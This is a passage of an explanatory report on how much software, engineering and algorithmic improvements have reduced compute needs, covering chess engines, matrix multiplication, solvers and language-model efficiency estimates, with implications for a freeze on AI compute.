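Stockfish 8 can run on a 1990s computer, but its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays enormous numbers of games. A change worth 5 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to only 50.7%. If half the games end in draws, it takes about 10,000 games to distinguish such a change from luck with reasonable confidence.

Hippke says Stockfish's test games usually last 30 seconds. At that length, 10,000 games take three and a half days on one core of a modern processor. The server in the Rebel experiment examined 1.5 million positions a second on each core. The 75 MHz Pentium was about 240 times slower, so it would have needed more than two years to examine as many positions as one of those cores could in three and a half days. Programmers in 1995 could have shared the work among many machines or played shallower games,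 but they could not have tested thousands of small changes in this way.

Newer versions took even more compute to develop, though the finished engine can still play on a cheap laptop. According to its January 2026 announcement, Stockfish 18 was trained on more than 100 billion positions that Leela's network had evaluated. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions.

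Christiano wanted the experiments to leave out any chess knowledge that took more compute to produce than people could have afforded in the old engine's day, because including it could greatly overstate what human research achieves. Hippke's 2021 tests excluded opening books and endgame tables, which store ready-made moves, but could not remove what the developers had learned from Fishtest. The test against Rebel also used a version of Stockfish with a trained network. The experiments therefore measure how well newer software plays on old computers. Programmers who had only those computers would have made fewer of the improvements, or made them later.

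*Estimating Idea Production* roughly estimates how much later. It measures research input by the number of Fishtest games, which grew 23% a year. In its fitted model, doubling the amount of testing makes software improve about 31% faster. If testing stayed constant, each doubling of efficiency would slow further progress by about 28%, so after a tenfold gain, progress would be a third as fast as it was originally. The link between testing and progress is statistically significant, but progress may partly cause the testing, since volunteers could be donating more computer time when the project looks promising.

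## Ordinary software: matrix multiplication and mathematical solvers

Chess programmers compete on playing strength, so they look for wasted operations to remove. Most other programmers have had less reason to, because computers kept getting faster and simple code is quicker to write. In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues examined how much faster this software could run. Shrinking transistors had driven chip progress for fifty years, but they expected the shrinking to reach its limits, so that further gains would have to come from software, algorithms and chip architecture.

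### Multiplying two matrices

Their example is the multiplication of two matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. For each entry of the result, a program multiplies the numbers in a row of one matrix by those in a column of the other and adds up the products. The code is only a few lines long, but for matrices with about 4,000 rows and columns it performs about 137 billion additions and multiplications. In an interview with MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Leiserson says that the first version took about six hours and the last less than half a second. Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the published speedups as 47 times for rewriting the Python code in C and 62,806 times for all the steps together.

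Lecture slides by FastCode time the same exercise in smaller steps and end with a similar total.

| Version | Seconds | Speedup over Python | Share of the machine's top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.01% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
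| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

The processor can't run Python code directly, so another program, the interpreter, reads each instruction and works out what to do, repeating this on every one of the 69 billion passes through the innermost loop. A compiler translates C code into the processor's own instructions once, before the program starts. Java falls between the two. The early C versions didn't use compiler optimization, a setting that makes the compiler do more work to produce fast instructions.

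Two of the steps save time on memory access. A processor fetches numbers from memory in groups of neighbours, and the original loops used only one number from each group before moving to another. Reordering the loops lets the program use the whole group. Splitting the matrices into blocks keeps the numbers in the small, fast memory next to the processor until the program has finished with them.

The other steps use circuits that had been idle. Running the loops in parallel spreads the work across the processor's cores instead of leaving it all to one. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once, whereas an ordinary instruction handles a single pair and leaves most of the core's arithmetic circuits unused.

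All nine versions do the same 137 billion operations, so the whole speedup comes from engineering, not a better algorithm. Such gains are limited, since a program that runs at 42% of the machine's top speed can become at most 2.4 times faster this way.

AI developers can't repeat most of this gain because they already have it. Intel's library for such calculations takes 0.41 seconds, about the same as the last row of the table, and a programmer can call it from Python with a single line. Training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Developers write the surrounding program in Python but leave the multiplications to libraries that specialists have tuned for each chip. Leiserson told MIT CSAIL that most applications would not see anything like a 60,000-fold gain.

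### How busy the chips are during training

The share of the chips' top speed that a training run puts to use is called model FLOPs utilisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it like this, where a token is a short fragment of text:

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ top speed of the chips

Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter, an adjustable number in the network. Making a prediction takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

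If the arithmetic stays the same, engineering can speed up a run by a factor of at most one divided by its utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips once the run is steady, and 18% if the slow periods after restarts are included. The maximum speedups are therefore 4.8-fold and 5.6-fold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to aim for utilisation above 40%.

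Nobody reaches 100%, so the realistic gain is smaller. Going from 21% to 40% would make training 1.9 times faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that speedup equals about seven months of algorithmic progress, and even the full 4.8-fold gain equals only 17 months.

Much of the lost time goes into coordination, because a large model does not fit on one chip and the chips have to exchange data and wait for each other. According to the same guide, communication takes about 10–15% of the time on 64 chips, and passing work from one group of chips to the next can leave them idle for another 15–25%. Spreading a job over randomly chosen machines in a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower. Good engineering recovers some of this time. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how custom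 code for the chips and a better way of dividing the work of adjusting the parameters made training on an American supercomputer up to 1.71 times as fast.

Low utilisation can also result from a better algorithm. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts, called experts, which saves many operations. But the chips still have to hold all the experts in memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that such a model needs more chips without giving each one more arithmetic to do, so communication takes a larger share of the time.

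A new design that needs 30% fewer operations but lowers utilisation from 40% to 28% uses the same number of chip-hours as the old one. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) therefore compares designs on both operations and chip-hours. Up to about 10²² operations, a model with fewer active parameters beats a rival when only operations are counted, but the result changes when operations are divided by utilisation. A FLOP cap would favour the design with fewer operations, while a chip shortage would favour the one that needs fewer chip-hours.

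The ceiling is not a forecast either. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports 1.43% utilisation for a model that recommends videos, which puts the ceiling at 70-fold. But such models mostly look up stored numbers and do little arithmetic, so faster arithmetic would hardly speed them up.

### Shorter numbers

A chip's top speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The figures for Beam use BF16, a 16-bit format, but recent chips are faster with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures how fast an 8-billion-parameter model trains in a 4-bit format, but compares that speed with the chip's 16-bit top speed. Each token takes about 58 billion operations and the 16-bit top speed is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100% utilisation would mean about 43,000 tokens a second per chip. A 4-bit run can go faster, so utilisation measured this way can exceed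 100%.

Developers usually keep some of the calculation in longer numbers to protect the model's quality, and this part soon dominates the running time. If 80% of the operations become four times faster and the rest don't change, the whole calculation takes 40% of the original time. The top speed therefore rises 2.5-fold, and the maximum speedup for a run at 21% utilisation rises from 4.8-fold to 12-fold.

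Using number formats with a higher top speed doesn't necessarily make training faster. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes about 30 days of training on 6,144 chips, partly in mixed formats and partly in BF16 alone. Throughput was roughly the same in both phases. Utilisation was higher with BF16, mainly because it is measured against the chips' top speed, which is lower in that format. Something other than arithmetic speed seems to have limited the run.

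The speedup from shorter number formats is also limited. Going from 16 bits to one takes only four halvings, so the speedup could not exceed 16-fold even if every halving doubled the speed and none harmed the model. A chip needs suitable circuits to benefit from a format, so if chip designs were frozen, developers would be limited to the formats that existing chips support.

### Logic solvers on a 1999 computer

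Programs for solving mathematical problems have instead improved mainly by needing fewer operations. A SAT solver takes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three modern solvers on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor, and three old solvers on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each solver solved on that computer and on one from its own time.

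| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Any of these three | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of these three | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each team solved 124 problems in total, counting any problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software has mattered at least as much as hardware.

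The gains from software and hardware depend on each other. The old solvers on the old computer solved 87 problems. New software alone adds 37 and new hardware alone adds 37, but both together add 111. New software therefore adds 74 problems on the 2019 computer but only 37 on the 1999 one, and 37 is the relevant figure for estimating how much software would have helped if chips had stopped improving in 1999.

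MapleSat19, which won the main solver competition of 2019, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three modern solvers on the old one. On the old computer it solved 77 problems, fewer than the 84 solved by MiniSat, which dates from 2008. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Christiano wanted to separate this kind of adaptation to bigger computers from other progress in chess engines.

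A large part of the improvement in SAT solvers came from one idea, clause learning. When the search reaches a contradiction, the solver works out which of its earlier choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out the same mistake in the rest of the search. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers with and without clause learning in a uniform style, free of hardware tricks. On the 2019 computer, the solver without clause learning solved 4 problems and the one with it solved 98. When both simplified the problems first, they solved 45 and 104.

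Researchers had often used these 200 problems to tune solvers, which may favour the modern team. Counts of solved problems also can't be converted into a yearly rate to compare with the figures for chess or language models, because that requires running times.

### Planning problems, 2001 to 2020

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured running times for two related kinds of problem. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several factories. It applies when costs and the use of limited resources grow in proportion to the quantities. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, which makes the problems much harder.

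For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020, running both on the same modern computer. To measure the speedup from hardware separately, they ran an old solver on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the modern computer.

| Source of the speedup | Linear | Mixed-integer | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 20 | 16% |
| Software | 9 | 50 | 12% linear, 22% mixed-integer |
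| Both | 180 | 1,000 | 30% linear, 41% mixed-integer |

These rates of software progress are well below the 1.5-fold a year that Hippke found for recent versions of Stockfish. The averages also hide large differences between problems. One mixed-integer problem took 54 seconds with the old software on the old computer and 1.6 seconds with the new software on the new computer, a 33-fold speedup, nearly all of which could come from the hardware alone. Another went from 32 hours to under three seconds, a speedup of almost 44,000-fold. On that problem, the old solver explored 28,354 branches of possible solutions, while the new one needed only one.

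The software factors are too low in one respect, because they leave out problems that the old solvers could not finish. A standard test collection has 149 problems that no old solver could solve within 24 hours, and modern solvers can solve many such problems in seconds. Koch and colleagues point out that adding more of these problems and giving the old solvers more time could make the measured speedup arbitrarily large. By their account, a problem nearly always becomes solvable because of a new algorithm. Hardware and software then both reduce the running time until the problem is easy, after which only faster hardware helps.

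In another respect, the factors are too high for judging a chip freeze, because modern solvers use up to eight cores and more than four gigabytes of memory, which a typical PC of 2001 didn't have. Modern solvers couldn't be tested on the old computer because nobody makes versions that run on it. An earlier study described by Koch and colleagues avoids part of this problem by using the same hardware and test set throughout. A 1991 version of the solver CPLEX solved 15% of 1,852 mixed-integer problems within the time limit, and the 2007 version solved 67%.

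In 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, which are better suited to tables full of numbers than to the mostly empty tables that solvers work with. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts acceleration by graphics processors among the advances in the field. Programmers could keep finding new uses for old chips in this way during a freeze.

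### How unevenly algorithms improve

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers. They collected 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem, from 57 textbooks and traced the improvements in each family through more than 1,100 papers.

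They count an improvement only if it changes how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. A simple method for sorting a list of n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n × log n. For a thousand items, the better method cuts the number of steps from a million to about 10,000, a 100-fold reduction. For a million items, the reduction is 50,000-fold.

Just under half of the families have hardly improved. Some already had the best possible method, and others may have received little attention. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because somebody replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. The typical family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for size one million and 28% for size one billion. Software improved faster than hardware in 18% of families for problems of size one thousand and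 in 43% for size one billion.

The yearly averages obscure long periods without algorithmic progress. Hardware improved steadily, whereas a family of algorithms typically improved in one or two large jumps. For example, arranging data in a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible took exponential time until 1971. Two discoveries that year made the time nearly proportional to the amount of data, and nobody has since found an exact method that scales better.

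Some discoveries never become useful. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors multiply very large matrices with far fewer operations than the row-by-column method, but Sherry and Thompson know of no working program for any of them. The overheads are so large that these algorithms would not save time at any practical size. They are an exception, since in most of the algorithm families Sherry and Thompson could check, the newer algorithms had no larger overheads than the old ones.

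These statistics can't show how fast AI algorithms improve, because they cover only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which neural network training doesn't. The effect of problem size may still apply to AI, since some training methods also save more compute in larger runs.

### Savings that run out

A one-off saving closes the gap to a known limit, such as a chip's top speed or the shortest usable number format. Each step leaves less to gain, and the total saving is easy to bound in advance. Clause learning is an example of continuing discovery, because nobody could have calculated beforehand how much it would save or when someone would think of it.

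Over a short freeze, engineering gains and algorithmic progress can look alike. Suppose developers double their utilisation in the first year and then stop improving it, while algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Effective compute per chip-hour rises sixfold in the first year and threefold in each of the next two, for a total of 54-fold. Algorithms contribute a factor of 27 and engineering a factor of two. A forecast based on the first year alone would have predicted 216-fold.

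New chips need new code, and so do new network designs, as the work on mixture-of-experts models shows. Tuning that code produces one-off savings again, but these mostly restore speed lost when the chip or design changed.

The discovery of better algorithms can also slow or stop, and no formula predicts when. Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Linear programming fits this pattern. Its algorithms became about a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001, or roughly 64% a year, according to earlier research cited by Koch and colleagues, but only nine times faster over the following two decades. The comparison is rough because the studies used different solvers and problems, but those differences can't easily explain such a large slowdown. If chips had stopped improving in 1987, far more software progress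 would still have been ahead than if they had stopped in 2001.

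## How much less compute it takes to match an older model

Trained neural networks vary in how well they perform, so researchers measure efficiency in AI by picking a level of performance that some model has already reached and finding the least training compute anyone has used to reach it since. If the first model needed 10²³ operations and a model released two years later needed 10²², the compute required fell tenfold, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

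Published estimates suggest that the compute needed to match an older model falls each year by a factor of between less than 2 and about 60. Much of the disagreement comes from which older model is matched, how performance is measured, and how much help later models got from stronger ones.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared later neural networks with AlexNet, a 2012 network that greatly improved image recognition. They trained the later networks, mostly from freely available code, and counted the operations each one used until it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many of these networks would have become much more accurate with further training, but the count stopped at that point.

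By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to match its performance. The required compute had halved every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, Moore's law would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains would have made AlexNet's performance roughly 480 times cheaper. If chips had stopped improving in 2012, the saving would still have been up to 44-fold, provided that researchers found the same designs.

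The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, halved every 17 months, which is almost the same rate. Other tasks improved faster over shorter periods. AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 and beat the original version only three months later with a fifth of the compute. That pace is unlikely to last, since a year of it would cut the compute needed by a factor of 625. The first system to do something new is often inefficient, and its developers can fix much of that soon afterwards.

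Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run and left out the compute that researchers spent searching for better designs. Their method also can't measure how much progress went into reaching a capability for the first time. Earlier methods might have needed an impossible amount of compute to match AlexNet, but a measurement that starts with AlexNet leaves out that improvement.

### Language models, 2012 to 2023

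Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Few of these models performed exactly alike, so they fitted one formula to all the results instead of looking for matching pairs. The formula builds on the finding that pretraining loss falls in a regular way as a model grows and reads more text. In simplified form:

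loss = minimum loss + A ÷ (g × N)^α + B ÷ (h × D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The factors g and h represent improvements in algorithms. Both equal 1 in the base year and grow by a fixed percentage each year. If g has reached 2, a model needs half as many parameters as in the base year to do equally well.

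Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of g × h. If g and h each grow 1.7-fold a year, a developer can reach the same loss a year later with 1.7 times fewer parameters and 1.7 times less text, which takes 2.9 times less compute.

The best estimate was that the compute needed to match an older model halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, which is close to Bengio and colleagues' threefold estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. The gain from switching to the Transformer alone equaled almost two years of progress at the average rate.

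Compute still contributed more to the improvement in language models than algorithms did. The study attributes 60–95% of the gain to larger training runs and 5–40% to better algorithms. As with the logic solvers, the value of each depends on how much of the other is already in place, so the calculation averages over the possible orders of adding them. Compute contributed more mainly because it grew faster. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

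The threefold rate warrants caution for two reasons. Developers adopted better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so the historical data can't cleanly separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues' analysis of chess had the same problem. The study also measures only how well models predict text, not what they learn in post-training.

### Many tests on one scale

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), tackled both problems. It measures capability by scores on tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other skills. Such tests usually become too easy within a few years, and a test that separates the newer models may be too hard for all the older ones, so a single test often can't usefully compare models from 2023 with models from 2025.

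The solution is to estimate the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Each model m has a capability C, and each test b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%. Two models can be compared without a test in common if other models link their tests. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 points a year.

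To find out how much of this came from algorithms, Ho and colleagues use a second formula, in which F is training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the training method is. The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models, which Meta trained in several sizes. The method stays the same within a family, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises capability by about 0.39 points.

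Once k is known, b can be calculated for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 points a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)), so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The gain of 0.3 points a year matters more than the sixfold saving for estimating the effect of a freeze on compute. It suggests that if training runs had stopped growing while research continued as before, the best models would have improved at a little over half their usual speed. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a difference of 1.05 points, would have taken about three and a half years, compared with just under two at the average pace. The remaining 0.25 points a year correspond to 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of fivefold.

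The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k, and the three Llama families give different values.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Saving per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better algorithms must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it. The uncertainty looks less extreme when expressed in capability. With compute held constant, models gain between 0.1 and 0.5 points a year, which is still a wide range, from a fifth to nine tenths of the usual rate of progress.

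When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once, the saving fell to 2.7-fold a year. This figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the calculation attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20-fold. All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which they didn't have enough data to test.

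### Is the rate really 60-fold a year?

Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler method that Hernandez and Brown had used for images. They divided the capability scale into narrow bands and tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each band. The annual reduction in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. They consider these figures less reliable than the sixfold estimate.

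Comparing two models released close together can greatly overstate how quickly the compute needed to match an older model falls. In 2025, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had been working in parallel, and xAI used much more compute, so OpenAI did not achieve the whole reduction in that month. Treating it as a monthly rate would imply a 244-million-fold reduction in a year.

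Another estimate, from December 2025, relied entirely on this kind of comparison and suggested that the saving might be 60-fold a year. It covered models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten tests. For every fifth point on the index, the author found each model that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through these models. The median slope was 16-fold a year. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale was 57-fold, which the author rounded to 60.

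A single level accounts for much of the gap between those two figures. At 45 points, compute requirements appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released over seven months. Without that level, and with the other weights unchanged, the average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median is less sensitive to such outliers.

A critic objected that the result came mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that both companies used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If other developers already had better methods when such a model came out, they could match it with less compute without discovering anything new. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with models like these and with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

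When the author repeated the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded that those models were not the main cause. The critic's other complaint, which was harder to answer, was that the method seemed too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. Some versions of the analysis gave savings of barely more than onefold a year, while others gave savings in the quadrillions.

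Their forecasts were nonetheless similar. Allowing for other evidence, the author expected a saving of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached its level in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the critic expected that about 3 × 10²³ would be enough to match it a year later, a 13-fold saving. Both thought that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

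A rate of 10- to 20-fold therefore seems a better summary of the evidence than 60-fold. Even that may overstate the improvement in what models can do, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions end up in training data. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use. A model that thinks longer before answering may match an older model with much less training compute, but the extra thinking uses compute every time it answers.

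Gaps in the data can distort the slopes too. Companies rarely reveal how much compute they used, so many leading models are missing from the data. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and perhaps with less compute. If it did, including it would make the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply.

### Catching up and moving ahead

All these comparisons hold performance fixed, so they measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to do something AI can already do. Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the best model that developers could train with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress can be used to estimate how soon a smaller developer could match today's leaders, but how far the leaders themselves could get under a chip freeze depends on progress at the frontier.

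Followers tend to progress faster than leaders because they know the capability is achievable and don't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. They can also often learn which methods work from publications, former employees of the leading company or the model itself.

But catching up need not be faster than frontier progress in every field. Measuring frontier progress in compute means estimating how much the old method would have needed to match the new model, and nobody trains a decade-old design at enormous scale to find out. In Hippke's chess tests, Rebel would have needed far more extra compute to match Stockfish 13 than Stockfish saved by matching Rebel. Where extra compute does little for an old method, a better method can save far more compute at the frontier than it saves in matching older models.

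The next table compares the estimates by how long it takes until a tenth of the original compute is enough.

| Estimate | Performance to be matched | Saving per year | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7-fold | 53 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss in predicting text | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, from 2023 | Capability across many tests | 6-fold | 15 months |
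| Catch-up estimate of December 2025, median | Average of ten tests | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Catch-up estimate of December 2025, weighted average | Average of ten tests | 57-fold | 7 months |

The rates rise from one row to the next, but progress may not have sped up by as much, because the rows also differ in what they measure. The 2024 language-model study covers only pretraining, while the two later estimates include post-training.

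### Help from stronger models

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, makes catch-up progress especially hard to interpret. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10²⁶ operations, then uses 10²⁴ operations to train a smaller model on the teacher's answers, and the smaller model performs almost as well. Counting only the smaller model's training run gives a 100-fold reduction in compute, even though that model could not have existed without the larger run.

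How much distillation matters depends on the restriction. If a rule stopped all new training runs above 10²⁵ operations, developers could still distill the large models that already exist, and the compute needed to match them would fall. But developers would have no new large models to distill. Distillation alone gives little reason to expect small models that are better than every existing model, so a catch-up rate that depends on it would overstate how fast the frontier could advance.

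Ho and colleagues' main calculation excludes models known to be distilled. Including them lowers the estimated reduction in compute from sixfold to fivefold a year, so they don't explain the high rate. But unreported distillation might explain it, because companies often don't say whether they distilled a model. Even leading models may have been distilled, and Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Developers also use existing models to write training data, and estimates for the final run rarely include the compute used to do so.

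ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a rough idea of how much followers gain. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Distillation is only part of the difference, because Chinese developers can also copy methods that American companies have already proved, or buy similar training tasks for less.

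Doubling the delay sharply reduces the annual rate. Suppose a follower matches a leading model with a tenth of its compute. The saving works out at 70-fold a year if this takes six and a half months, but less than eightfold if it takes thirteen and a half. The tenfold saving is only an example, but it shows how a follower's head start could explain most of the gap between the lower and higher estimates.

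### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

All the estimates for recent language models rely on outsiders' guesses about training compute. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of these set new performance records.

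According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute was used to train Claude, and that some of the models used far less than 10²⁶ operations. If outside estimates are too high for recent models but about right for older ones, the studies above have underestimated algorithmic progress. But an upper limit for most of a year's models isn't enough to calculate a new annual rate of progress.

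Kaplan's claim and the finding that compute accounted for 60–95% of progress don't necessarily contradict each other, because they cover different periods and measure different things. The 60–95% figure covers progress in predicting text, and only up to 2023. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't show up in pretraining loss. A model with a lower loss can even be less capable. In IT之家's figures, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index.

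Since then the two measures have diverged in the other direction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital notes that capability scores have not sped up as much, and that researchers disagree about what this means. An efficiency rate based on loss can therefore overstate or understate progress in capabilities, depending on the year. This also complicates proposals to limit AI development by pretraining loss.

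Yearly rates from before 2026 may be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from roughly 1.3 to three times (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems that help with AI research.

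The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup may only mean that it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

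The public scores fit both explanations, but the two have different consequences for a freeze on compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses a great deal of compute, and a developer can switch to it only once. If AI systems are instead finding better algorithms faster than people did, a freeze would not stop that progress as long as the systems had enough chips to run on and to test their ideas. Kaplan gives considerable weight to algorithms but still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

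## Training old and new language-model recipes side by side

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that such high measured rates could come from better training data or from scale-dependent improvements, which save more compute in larger training runs. It is hard to separate these explanations by comparing published models, but researchers can do so by training old and new recipes themselves and changing one thing at a time.

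### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the progress from 2012 to 2023, over which the regression estimate of 2.8-fold a year compounds to a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced single components with older ones, an experiment called an ablation. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which is poor but achievable by every version.

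| Newer component | What it does | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each attention step, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the values inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
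| Newer learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are over time | under 1.05-fold |

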